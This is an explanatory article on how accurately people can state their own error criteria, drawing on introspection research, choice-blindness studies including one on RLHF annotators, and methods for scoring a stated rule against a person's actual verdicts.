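# Can people accurately state the standards by which they judge something wrong?

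## What it means to state an error criterion accurately

An error criterion is the standard by which a person judges an output, answer or act to be wrong. Suppose an employee at an online shop checks a program's draft replies to customers. She reads a hundred drafts, sends seventy and rejects thirty. Her manager asks her for the rule, so that a colleague or the program can apply it without her. She writes, "Reject any reply that promises something we may not deliver."

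The standard a person states after judging a hundred drafts may or may not describe how she judged them. Psychologists have argued since at least the 1970s about how well people can report the reasons for their own judgements. This matters when someone acts on the explanation, such as when a second examiner marks from the first one's scheme or a language model grades text by criteria that a user typed in. Settling the question with evidence requires a measurable definition of "accurately".

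### Noticing, being rightly sure, and saying why

A person who notices that a draft is wrong has some degree of confidence in that judgment, which may or may not be warranted. Saying what makes the draft wrong is a separate ability. People can detect errors, or know how much to trust their judgments, without being able to explain what is wrong.

In research on perception and memory, Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish how well a person tells apart states of the world (type 1 performance) from how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones (type 2). The checker's type 1 performance is how well she rejects bad drafts and passes good ones. To measure type 2, one would ask her to rate her confidence from 1 to 4 after each verdict and see whether her ratings are higher for the verdicts she got right. Fleming and Lau call this sensitivity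 and distinguish it from bias, the overall level of confidence. A checker who marks every verdict "certain" has high confidence but no sensitivity. One who marks every verdict "unsure" out of modesty also shows no sensitivity, even if she knows quite well which verdicts were shaky. Someone who sorts drafts no better than chance cannot have confidence that tracks her successes, because those successes are luck.

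Neither measurement requires the checker to explain anything. A checker could do well on both and still have nothing to write when the manager asks how they judge the drafts. A new employee might recite the handbook perfectly and still let bad drafts through.

### The criterion in use and the stated criterion

A person's criterion in use is the standard their verdicts follow, which an observer infers from those verdicts. Their stated criterion is the standard they give when asked. In the shop, the stated criterion is the sentence about promises, and the criterion in use is whatever standard separated the thirty drafts from the seventy and would separate the next hundred.

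Chris Argyris and Donald Schön made nearly the same distinction in *Theory in Practice*, their 1974 book on how professionals learn. In passages collected in Gall's *Implications of Argyris & Schon's Theory in Practice*, they call the account a person offers on request an "espoused theory" and what governs the person's conduct a "theory-in-use". They note that the person may be unaware that the two conflict. They compare inferring a theory-in-use from behaviour to inferring the principles of grammar from speech, which means devising better and better constructions to account for the regularities. This is difficult because more than one rule can fit the same verdicts. If every draft that promised too much was also long, the thirty rejections are not enough to tell whether the checker objects to the excessive promises or to the length, and somebody has to show her a short draft that promises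 too much.

Argyris and Schön describe the espoused theory as one to which the person "gives allegiance", which points to a second ambiguity. When asked for her rule, the checker may report how she has been judging or announce how she intends to judge from now on, and she could use the same sentence for both. If a colleague finds a draft on which the checker's rule and verdict conflict, the checker can revise either one. Writers do something similar with *iRULER* (2026), a system in which they compose a rubric (a written list of criteria for scoring work) and apply it to real samples of writing to check it against their internal standards. But only a report can be inaccurate, and to test one, an investigator has to hold the verdicts fixed and check whether the stated rule matches them.

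Both criteria are also distinct from the facts about the drafts. Suppose the shop accepts returns for thirty days, but the checker believes it accepts them for only fourteen. She rejects every draft that offers a refund in the third week, and when asked, she says so. Her standard is wrong, and a manager who wants correct replies should tell her the actual policy, but she has stated her standard accurately.

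For some faults, no such outside fact exists. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates domains in which people such as editors, juries and voters decide what a work is worth from those in which fixed criteria decide, as with a compiler or a proof checker. A wrong refund date can be checked much as a compiler checks code, but people have to judge whether a reply is "too cold", so a stated criterion for that fault can only be compared with their verdicts. Many jobs involve both kinds of judgment. The paper counts software engineering among the domains that people decide, because a person chooses whether to merge the code even after it compiles.

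### Scoring a stated rule

We can measure how accurate the checker's statement is by having someone else apply her rule to drafts she has already judged, then comparing the two sets of judgments. If she applied the rule herself, her unspoken sense of what is wrong could influence the results. The drafts should be ones she wasn't looking at when she wrote the rule, since almost anyone can write a rule that fits the cases they have just read.

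Suppose that the rule flags 25 of the 100 drafts, and that 18 of those are among the 30 she rejected.

| | Rule flags | Rule passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker rejects | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Checker accepts | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Recall is the share of her rejections that the rule catches, here 18 of 30, or 60%. She sees some fault in the other 12 that her stated rule does not cover. Precision is the share of flagged drafts that she rejected, here 18 of 25, or 72%. The other 7 suggest that the rule is too broad, or that she allows exceptions she did not mention. Which shortfall is worse depends on how the shop uses the rule. If it sends every unflagged reply automatically, the 12 misses reach customers, while the 7 false alarms take up only a few minutes of somebody's time.

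Agreement is the share of drafts that the rule and the checker both reject or both accept. They both reject 18 of the 100 drafts and both accept 63, so agreement is 81%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that flagged nothing would still agree with her on the 70 drafts she accepts.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement p<sub>e</sub> that one would expect if the two lists had nothing to do with each other:

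κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

The checker rejects 30% of drafts and the rule flags 25%, so by chance they would both reject 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% and both accept 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%. Expected agreement is therefore 60%, and kappa is (0.81 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.525. The rule that flags nothing has a kappa of zero, and hers is a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

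Kappa can mislead on its own, so it is safer to report recall and precision next to it. A kappa of 0.53 counts as "moderate" on one widely used scale, but that scale was proposed without evidence for its cut-offs. Kappa also depends on how often the checker and the rule each reject drafts. If each had rejected half of them, the same 81% agreement would give a kappa of 0.62. And because the rule flagged 25 drafts while she rejected 30, kappa could not exceed 0.875, even if she had rejected all 25 flagged drafts.

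A rule should not be expected to agree perfectly with the checker, because she does not agree perfectly with herself. If she sees the same drafts again a month later, she will reverse some verdicts, particularly on drafts near the line. If she rejects a particular draft eight times in ten, a fixed rule can match her at most 80% of the time, however well she worded it, because it must always either flag the draft or pass it. Two of her own readings would match only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Her agreement with herself therefore tends to slightly underestimate the best score a rule could reach. If two independent passes agree on 90% of drafts, that best score lies between 90% and about 95%, and a rule's score of 81% should be judged against that range. Spangher and colleagues include a separate term in their model of preference for such noise and purely personal taste, since no rule will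 capture either.

A good score doesn't show how the checker arrived at her rule. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, point out that people can accurately report the causes of a judgement without observing them, provided that the real cause is conspicuous and is the one anybody would suspect. A colleague who had never met the checker might have written the same rule. An accurate rule is therefore not enough to show that she has introspective access, meaning knowledge of her own mental process that an observer of her behaviour would lack. Testing for that requires scoring the colleague's guess as well.

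### Four places where a statement can fail

The twelve misses and seven false alarms could have arisen at any of four points between the checker's judgement and the colleague's list, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

She may be unable to tell what standard she is using. Perhaps a stiff greeting put her off some of the drafts without her noticing, and the rule about promises is her guess at what would put off a sensible person. Her explanation would then be a confabulation, the psychologists' term for a sincere explanation that does not describe what produced the judgement.

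A person may easily pick out cold replies, much as she would hear a wrong note, but have no words for the standard she is using. According to Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), a person who holds information in non-verbal form has to take the extra step of recoding it into language before reporting it. Some of the information may be lost in that step.

A person may have no settled standard to report. The checker has no opinion on apologies that admit legal fault until she reads one in the forty-first draft, and her verdict on that draft becomes her policy. A rule she wrote after the fortieth draft could fit all her earlier judgments and still fail to match many of her later ones, even if she remembered accurately and had the words she needed.

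A reader can also misunderstand the criterion. Someone who asks a colleague to flag "promises" may mean only delivery dates, but the colleague also flags "we will look into it". Ericsson and Simon, drawing on earlier work by Werner and Kaplan, note that the descriptions people make for their own later use are compact and full of private references, and that finding terms another person will understand takes further work. When the reader is a language model, the writer may not know what other text the model receives. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) describes people who wrote criteria for a model and spelled out terms such as "inclusive" or added their own instructions, possibly because they could not see the model's prompt.

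These failures can produce identical scores, but further tests can help to tell them apart. If the checker judges the same drafts twice, scattered reversals suggest noise, while a steady shift in one direction suggests that her standard is still changing. If several colleagues apply her rule and disagree among themselves, at least part of the problem is how they interpret it. If they agree with one another but disagree with her, the problem is either her access to her own standard or her wording of it. To separate these two, one can look for a rule that fits her verdicts better. If a plain sentence fits them far better than hers does, her standard could be put into words and she did not find them. If no such sentence turns up, but a model trained on her verdicts predicts new ones well, her standard is probably hard to put into words. This last inference is the weakest, because a good sentence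 may exist that nobody has thought of yet.

### Four views, and the questions that divide them

Nisbett and Wilson hold that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind a judgement, so they guess at their standards by citing whatever seems a plausible cause. Ericsson and Simon hold that people report well on what they attended to at the time, and that poor reports come from questions about things they never attended to. Researchers in related work ask people for attribute weights, meaning how strongly each feature of a case affects their verdict. A third view, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is that people know more than they can say, and their verdicts draw on tacit knowledge that they do not or cannot put into words. The fourth view is that people form the standard while judging. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes the resulting circle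 among people who grade a language model's outputs. They need criteria to grade, but they also need to grade to find their criteria, which then shift (criteria drift).

One person could fit all four descriptions in a single afternoon, guessing about greetings and reporting correctly on refunds. As general accounts, however, they lead to different expectations on these questions:

- Does the checker's statement predict her verdicts better than the guess of an outsider who knows the job? If people guess at their standards, it should do so rarely. If they report what they attended to, it should do so often.
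- How much does the way of asking matter? Ericsson and Simon would expect a question about one particular draft, put straight away, to beat "What is your rule?" at the end of the day. If the standard is tacit, better questions should help for a while and then stop helping. If she forms it as she goes, a good question may create the standard that it seems to uncover.
- Can anybody write a rule that matches her verdicts as well as a model trained on them? The guessing view is quite compatible with a yes, since the rule might be simple and obvious to everyone except her. The tacit view predicts a gap that survives a long search.
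- Does she apply the same standard to the last draft as to the first? Only the view that standards form during judging makes systematic change the normal case.
- Does putting the standard into words alter her later verdicts? Ericsson and Simon expect an effect only when the request makes people verbalise something they would not otherwise have attended to. If standards form during judging, writing one down should often change what comes next. If they are tacit, the risk is that she starts to favour the features she can name.
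- What does a system gain by learning from her explanations as well as her verdicts? Where people report well, one sentence could do the work of hundreds of labelled drafts. Where they guess, the same sentence may teach the system a plausible falsehood; where the standard is tacit, a true but incomplete rule; and where it is still forming, a rule that she will have dropped by the following week.

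## The view that people guess at their own standards

When the checker in the shop is asked why she rejected a draft, she can usually answer at once. According to Nisbett and Wilson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, she draws on common beliefs about what makes a reply bad, finds one that fits the draft, and mistakes it for a memory of how she judged. If they are right, a manager who asks for her rule learns what people generally think is wrong with business letters, but little about how she judges them.

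Proponents of this view argue that people often fail to notice what influenced a judgement but still explain it fluently. These explanations match the predictions of outsiders who know only a description of the case. Since the outsiders have no access to the person's mind, proponents conclude that the most likely source of both the explanations and the predictions is a shared set of theories about what causes such judgements.

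### Influences that people miss

In the best-known of their studies, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, so differences in knit or sheerness cannot have determined the choices. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when giving a reason, and when asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no, often with a worried look. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that people were following a shopper's habit of looking along the row and waiting until the end to choose.

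The identical stockings make the error undeniable, but they also make the case unusual. A shopper may have a good standard for stockings and still be unable to use it to choose among four identical pairs. The study shows that people overlook what breaks a tie, but not that they would misreport their standard if one pair had a hole in it.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the relevant pair doubled the share of students who gave the target word (for detergent, "Tide") from 10% to 20% across eight such cues. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never cited one as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. But about half the students who gave a target word after memorising its pair would have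 given it anyway, and for them "my mother uses it" could be the whole explanation.

The experiment closest to fault-finding used interviews with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half the students watched an interview in which he was warm, and half watched one in which he was cold and rigid. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the warm version found these features attractive, while a majority of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said that his accent and mannerisms had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made those features irritating. A marker who dislikes an essay could likewise become irritated by its phrasing, and then sincerely name the phrasing as the fault.

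People also credit influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description changed the emotional impact that students reported by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact.

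Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't use their results to estimate how often people are wrong about ordinary judgements. They add that their own predictions about which factors would matter were no better than their subjects' reports, so these influences are evidently hard to guess even for professionals.

### Fluent answers that outsiders share

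If people had no access to their reasons, we might expect them to say so, and sometimes they do. A man asked how he retrieved his mother's maiden name will say that it just came to him, but if he is asked why he likes a colleague, he will readily give reasons. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people draw such reasons from their culture's theories about why people like, choose or avoid things. Somebody who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may have asked herself why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that this party hadn't included people she strongly disliked. Where their culture offers no theory, people look for a cause that seems to resemble the effect.

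Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long application from a candidate for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts about her from reader to reader: whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was someone the reader would soon meet. The readers rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. Then they said how much each fact had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers didn't see the application and only answered questions such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

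In this design, the true effect of a fact is the average rating from readers whose version included it minus the average from readers whose version left it out. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
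| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |

The readers correctly reported what had influenced their judgements of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were also accurate, correlating 0.98 with the true effects. For the other three judgements, the readers' reports bore little relation to what had influenced them, and the observers' guesses were about as inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were applying the same theories, which work well for intelligence because the culture is fairly explicit about what counts as evidence of it. They therefore count a correct report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

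The guessing view allows for accurate reports when the real cause is obvious and few other factors seem plausible but had no effect. University admissions officers should do reasonably well, because they have learned explicit rules for weighing an application and other people correct them when they stray. In the shop, the checker should be right about refund dates, and so should anyone who has read the handbook. When she judges a reply "too cold", she is more like the readers who had to say why they liked the candidate. This is a problem for the manager, who already has the handbook and wants the checker's account of the faults it doesn't cover.

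### What a comparison of groups can hide

Each of Nisbett and Bellows's readers saw a single application, either with or without the spilled coffee, so the coffee's effect on any one reader is unknown and can't be compared with her report. The true effects are differences between groups, and the reports in the table are averages too.

Averages can hide a good deal of self-knowledge. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the candidate one point more, because they find clumsiness endearing, and the other half like the candidate one point less, and every reader knows which way her own judgement moved. The average effect and the average reported effect are both zero, so an observer who guesses "no effect" is exactly right. The comparison would show no advantage for the readers, even though each knew something about herself that the observer did not. To detect that advantage,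 an investigator needs many judgements from each person, which is what researchers collected when they compared choosers with observers in 2025.

Each correlation also covers only five facts, and with five points a correlation of 0.14 is statistically compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.85 and 0.9. In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and that Nisbett and Wilson define a cause in a way that prevents the subject from knowing it. Smith and Miller also reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes.

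A match between subjects' and observers' answers also doesn't show that the subjects were guessing. A driver may know that she braked because the light turned red, even though any passer-by would give the same explanation. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), John Adair and Barry Spinner made the related argument that relying on this similarity confounds the test. They also thought that demand characteristics, the cues that suggest which answer the experimenter wants, could account for the data. The Updike study looks open to this objection, because a reader who has just been shown a paragraph again and asked how it affected her may well assume that it did.

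Smith and Miller called the whole position unfalsifiable, which is only partly fair. Nisbett and Wilson accept that reports more accurate than the observers' guesses would count against them, but they also prepare an explanation for such a result. People have private knowledge of what they were attending to, what they intended and how they have reacted before. Nisbett and Wilson class all of this as knowledge of mental content, not of the process that produced the judgement. They can therefore attribute a person's greater accuracy to knowledge of content and keep their claim about process.

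The psychologist Peter White spent much of the 1980s on this dispute. In 1980 he tried to refute Nisbett and Wilson by showing that people report more accurately when they remember the events of the process. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed his data and found no evidence for this. By 1987 White himself considered the original claim untestable. He wrote that nobody had defined the line between process and content, and that nobody could assume better access would make reports more accurate. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) quotes this passage at length and cites his 1988 ten-year review as the careful record of a debate that had stalled.

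The distinction between process and content matters less to someone who wants to know a standard than it did to the psychologists. If the checker knows that she was looking at the delivery date when she rejected a draft, she can tell the manager, who won't mind whether this counts as process. The guessing view accepts that she can know this. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection differently, arguing that the stockings study asked about the causes of a decision when the proper object of introspection is the deciding itself. A shopper could observe her own deciding accurately and still not know that position had influenced it. This may be a successful defense of introspection, but it does little for the manager, who also needs to know about causes that change verdicts, whether or not anyone could have introspected them.

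People can miss an influence on their judgments and still state a mostly accurate standard. Nisbett and Wilson accept that the hidden influences in their studies may often have been necessary for a response without being sufficient, so people may have been right to name something else as more important. Suppose a stiff greeting tipped the checker into rejecting 5 of the 30 drafts she marked as bad, without her knowing it, and her rule about promises accounts for the other 25. Her rule still has a recall of 83%, and the manager might even prefer a rule that leaves out the greeting.

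### Reasons for choices that people did not make

A group average can't show that any one person's report is false. To do that, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then slid that photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a hidden card to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen.

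The study had 120 participants and 354 swapped trials. Participants noticed 46 of the swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when every later claim to have noticed is included. They noticed swaps more often when they could take as long as they liked, but no more often when the two faces looked quite different than when they looked similar. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness."

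Most participants went on to explain the choice. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and certain as the rest. A few were demonstrably false because they named something that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde, so those particular participants were confabulating. Other explanations fitted only the face that the participant had originally picked. Some participants praised a smile while holding a picture of a woman who wasn't smiling, so part of their first judgement had survived.

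In their 2006 follow-up, Johansson and colleagues collected reasons from another 80 people, who failed to notice 72.5% of the swaps. They compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones, first by counting types of word and then with a statistical method that maps texts by similarity of meaning. They found very few differences. On a radical reading, which the group had suggested in 2005, this casts doubt on the explanations of real choices too, because nothing shows that they are more genuine. But a true reason and an invented one can both be expressed in the same stock phrase, such as "nice eyes", which fits almost any face, so similar wording is weak evidence of where either came from.

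Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to people who judge the output of language models. Developers commonly train such models on human choices between pairs of answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wu hired 50 people online to make these choices. Each person compared 20 pairs and wrote a justification for ten of their choices. For four of those ten, the page showed the answer the person had rejected, under a heading that identified it as the one they had chosen.

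Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. Thirty-nine of the 50 missed all four of theirs, and the other 11 made all 18 detections. One participant, choosing between two answers to why Lucifer is called the morning star, picked the one that linked the name to Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The page then showed the other answer, that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, citing the claim about brightness. Many of the other justifications also described the swapped-in answer.

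### A forgotten choice or an unknown standard

The 91% figure needs careful interpretation because the justification page in Wu's experiment showed only one answer, without its original letter. To object, a participant had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts she had just preferred, in a session with twenty such pairs. If the page had shown both answers, she could have judged them again and spotted a mismatch far more easily.

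Participants may also have noticed a swap without objecting to it. Wu used language models to code the justifications, and a swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the answer shown was not the one she had selected. If she only called it a poor answer, the swap counted as undetected. Nine people who hadn't objected during the task described the swap in the questionnaire afterwards. Wu takes them to show that awareness doesn't protect people from going along with a swap, but it seems at least as likely that some paid workers assumed the website had made a mistake and carried on. Some of the justifications coded as undetected were also based on the answer the participant had originally chosen, as in the experiment with faces. So 91% is better read as an upper limit on how often people failed to notice the swap.

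Many of the choices may also have reflected only weak preferences. Wu's participants agreed with the labels already attached to the pairs only 56.1% of the time (a kappa of about 0.12), where chance would give 50%. The dataset's researchers and annotators had agreed on 63% (a kappa of 0.26), so the material was evidently difficult, and perhaps some of Wu's participants were careless. Low agreement can't show that any one participant lacked a standard, since a person may consistently disagree with everybody else. Testing that would require giving people the same pairs twice. But when two answers seem about equally good, people can easily forget which one they preferred and find something good to say about the other. Similarly, when Wu ran the experiment on language models, the models accepted a false account of their choice more readily if their original preference had been weak.

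A more serious problem is that noticing a swap and knowing one's own standard are different abilities. Somebody can know exactly what she looks for in an answer and forget which of two she picked. The participant with the Lucifer question said, roughly, that a good answer is specific and accurate. This was false as an explanation of that choice, but it could well be the participant's real standard, applied to the wrong text and with a poor grasp of astronomy. The swap alone can't show whether it is. To find out, one would score "specific and accurate" against the same participant's other choices, as one scores the checker's rule against her drafts.

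There is also some evidence that people keep track of a choice by what they did as well as by what they liked. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) arranged for participants to get the face they wanted after making the wrong movement to get it. Participants rejected the face with very high confidence, and the mistaken rejection altered their later preferences. If the memory of a movement can override a preference, whether someone notices a swap depends partly on things unrelated to their criteria.

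Poor memory doesn't explain everything, though. A participant who had forgotten her choice could have said that she no longer knew why she made it, but participants with the swapped faces gave such empty answers no more often than usual. Choice blindness therefore supports the second step of Nisbett and Wilson's argument, for individuals as well as for groups, by showing that people can give a fluent and confident reason without remembering the judgement behind it. Choice blindness gives much less support to the conclusion that people don't know what they generally look for.

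### Overrating what one can explain

If people do guess, they don't feel as if they are guessing. Nisbett and Wilson think this is partly because the guesses go uncorrected. An insomniac who blames the stress in his life can always find some stress, and if he sleeps well in the most stressful week of the year, he can suppose that the stress exhausted him. They also expect people to feel certain whenever a cause is conspicuous and plausible, even if it had no effect. The manager could then infer from the checker's confidence in her rule about promises that promises are the sort of thing people object to.

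Psychologists have measured a similar overconfidence in an area where correction is possible. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, including a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of these, tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower than before they tried to explain. This overconfidence, called the illusion of explanatory depth, was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

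One explanation for the pattern is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. "How does this work?" can mean how to operate a thing or how its parts produce the result, and *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people who know how to operate a thing may believe they also know how its parts produce the result. The checker can apply her standard well and has just done so a hundred times, so she might naturally feel that she could also state it.

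Rozenblit and Keil's study supports this view only by analogy, since explaining a zipper doesn't require access to one's own mind. The analogy also fails in how people discover their mistakes. Rozenblit and Keil's participants found out that they understood less than they had thought. An explanation of a zipper that skips a step has a visible gap, and it can be compared with an expert's. The checker's rule, "Reject any reply that promises something we may not deliver", has no visible gap, whether or not it describes what she does, and no expert can give her the correct account of her own standard. The nearest substitute is to show her the drafts on which her rule fails.

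## The view that people report their standards well when asked properly

Ericsson and Simon agree that people often misreport what influenced them, but they attribute this to being asked about things they never attended to. On their account, a manager who wants to know the checker's standard should ask the checker what she noticed in a draft, soon after she noticed it, and work out the rule separately.

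Ericsson and Simon drew mostly on experiments in learning and problem-solving. Researchers who study everyday choices have since measured how accurate people's reports are by asking them how much each feature of a case mattered, then comparing the answers with the weights inferred from their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found that people were much more accurate than decision scientists had predicted.

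### Reporting what one attended to

Ericsson and Simon start from a simple model of memory. A person can directly put into words whatever she is attending to, because it is in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at once. Some of it passes into long-term memory, where she may later find it, miss it, or confuse it with something similar. If she never attended to something, she cannot retrieve it, though she can still give an answer.

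A report is therefore most trustworthy when a person describes something she attended to, does so at the time or very soon afterwards, and isn't asked for reasons. Suppose the checker reads a draft and thinks, "Thursday? We can't do Thursday." If she says so aloud, or the manager asks what she was thinking as she put the draft down, she only has to repeat the thought. If the manager asks why the draft was bad, she has to connect the thought to her verdict, and that connection may never have been in her mind. Ericsson and Simon think that for many activities people may not have access to their reasons at all.

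Practice reduces what people can report, because the steps of a well-rehearsed task stop passing through short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon cite a 1966 experiment by Dean and Martin in which people studied lists that could link pairs of items, then learned the pairs. Most people said they had used at least one of these links, but a group that practised for ten more rounds reported them less often. Likewise, an examiner who has marked essays for twenty years might be able to say less about how she does it than she could in her first term.

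Ericsson and Simon have the least trust in the kind of question the manager asked, which was for a general rule after a hundred drafts. If the checker knew her procedure and followed it every time, she could recall it. But she could also generalise from three or four drafts she remembered, judge a few again in her head and infer what she must have done, or describe how people ought to check letters. The manager would hear the same sort of answer in each case. Ericsson and Simon prefer the approach of John Flanagan, who studied pilots returning from combat. He asked each pilot to think of a particular occasion when he had felt acutely disoriented, and to describe what he saw, heard or felt. Nisbett and Wilson, by contrast, asked readers of the Updike extract how they would have reacted to a version they had not read, which nobody could answer from memory.

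Leading questions cause a similar problem. If the manager asks, "Did the delivery date bother you?", the checker can say yes without remembering anything, whereas if she brings up the date herself and describes what was wrong with it, her answer is better evidence that she remembers noticing it.

The closest thing in Ericsson and Simon's review to a test of a stated rule is a pair of experiments by Wilson from the mid-1970s. People learned to tell examples of a concept from non-examples, writing down their rule as they went, and sorted a test series. A week later they sorted the series again using their written rules, and newcomers sorted it using only those rules. The learners' second sorts resembled the newcomers' sorts more than their own first ones, so the learners had originally known something they didn't write down. But the loss was modest, since all the sorts agreed closely even though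 the average rule was about eight words long. Rules that people wrote at the very start or after mastering the concept were almost complete, and most discrepancies came from rules written halfway through learning.

These results are encouraging for the manager, but in such experiments someone has defined the concept in advance, so we know that a sentence can state it adequately. Nobody has defined "too cold" for the checker, so there may be no sentence that adequately states that standard.

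Explaining errors by lack of attention can also be circular. If the accuracy of a report is the only evidence of whether the person attended, no result could count against the theory. Ericsson and Simon discuss a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier gave people a hint while they worked on a puzzle involving a pendulum. People who described reaching the solution in a single step didn't mention the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did. This fits the theory, but the description of the steps and the mention of the hint both come from the same person's account. A better test would record what people looked at without asking them, and researchers later did this with doctors.

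### Measuring self-insight

To compare a person's account with her judgements, researchers need both in the same form. The usual method is to describe each case by a list of attributes and to assume that the person adds them up, giving some more weight than others:

judgement = constant + w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>k</sub>x<sub>k</sub> + error

Each x is the case's score on one attribute, and each w is that attribute's weight. The error term covers whatever the attributes don't explain, including inconsistency. *Determinants of linear judgment* traces this approach to a series of papers from 1964 that showed how statistical methods could capture a judge's weights.

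In the shop, an investigator might ask the checker to rate the quality of a hundred drafts and someone else to score each draft for realistic promises, warmth and clarity. To put the three attributes on a common scale, the investigator subtracts each attribute's average from its scores and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. A regression then finds the weights that predict the checker's ratings with the smallest total squared error. If the checker only accepts or rejects drafts, a related model uses the weighted sum of the scores to predict the probability of a rejection.

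Suppose the fitted weights are 0.7 for promises, 0.2 for warmth and 0.1 for clarity. The checker is asked to divide one point among the three attributes by how much each mattered, and answers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Researchers commonly measure self-insight by the correlation between the two sets of weights, which is 0.98 here.

This score is too high for someone who has doubled the weight of clarity and taken almost a third off the weight of promises. The correlation is high because she got the pattern right, and it isn't lowered by her weights being too close together. The average gap between the stated and fitted weights, here 0.13, does reflect this error, so it helps to report both.

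A fitted weight also depends on which drafts the checker saw. She may truthfully say that nothing is worse than admitting legal fault, but if only one draft in the hundred does so, that attribute explains very little of the variation in her ratings, and its fitted weight on the common scale will be small. This is consistent with what she said, because the weight reflects how much such admissions mattered across this batch, and she was describing how much one matters when it occurs.

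The statistical model may also be wrong. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such studies compare a statistician's inference of a person's policy from her judgements with her own description of it, and that either can be wrong. Perhaps the checker rejects any draft with an impossible promise and considers warmth only in the rest. She then has no fixed weight for warmth, so if she has to give one on the form, she misdescribes herself and gets a low score for self-insight even if she knows exactly how she judges drafts.

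### Doctors who knew what they had looked at

*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) describes the classic studies, in which people made a series of judgements, often more than a hundred, and then said how heavily they had weighed each cue. People usually cite Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein's 1971 review of this work for its finding that judges overstate the weight they give to minor cues and understate how far they rely on one or two major ones. The checker who says 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 when her fitted weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 makes this mistake.

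*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) offers a possible explanation. The researchers recorded which pieces of information 30 British family doctors selected while making judgements about prescriptions. They also asked the doctors to rate how much each piece influenced them, and used a regression-style analysis to estimate how much it had affected their judgements. The ratings resembled the pattern of what the doctors had selected, but not of what had affected their judgements. The researchers suggest that doctors may know how much they attend to information.

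That is what Ericsson and Simon would expect, and it could explain why people overstate minor cues. A doctor who looks up every patient's age will remember doing so, even if age rarely changes what she prescribes. Similarly, the checker may read every greeting carefully but rarely reject a draft because of one. If she tells the manager that greetings matter to her, she is accurately describing what she pays attention to, but not what decides her verdicts.

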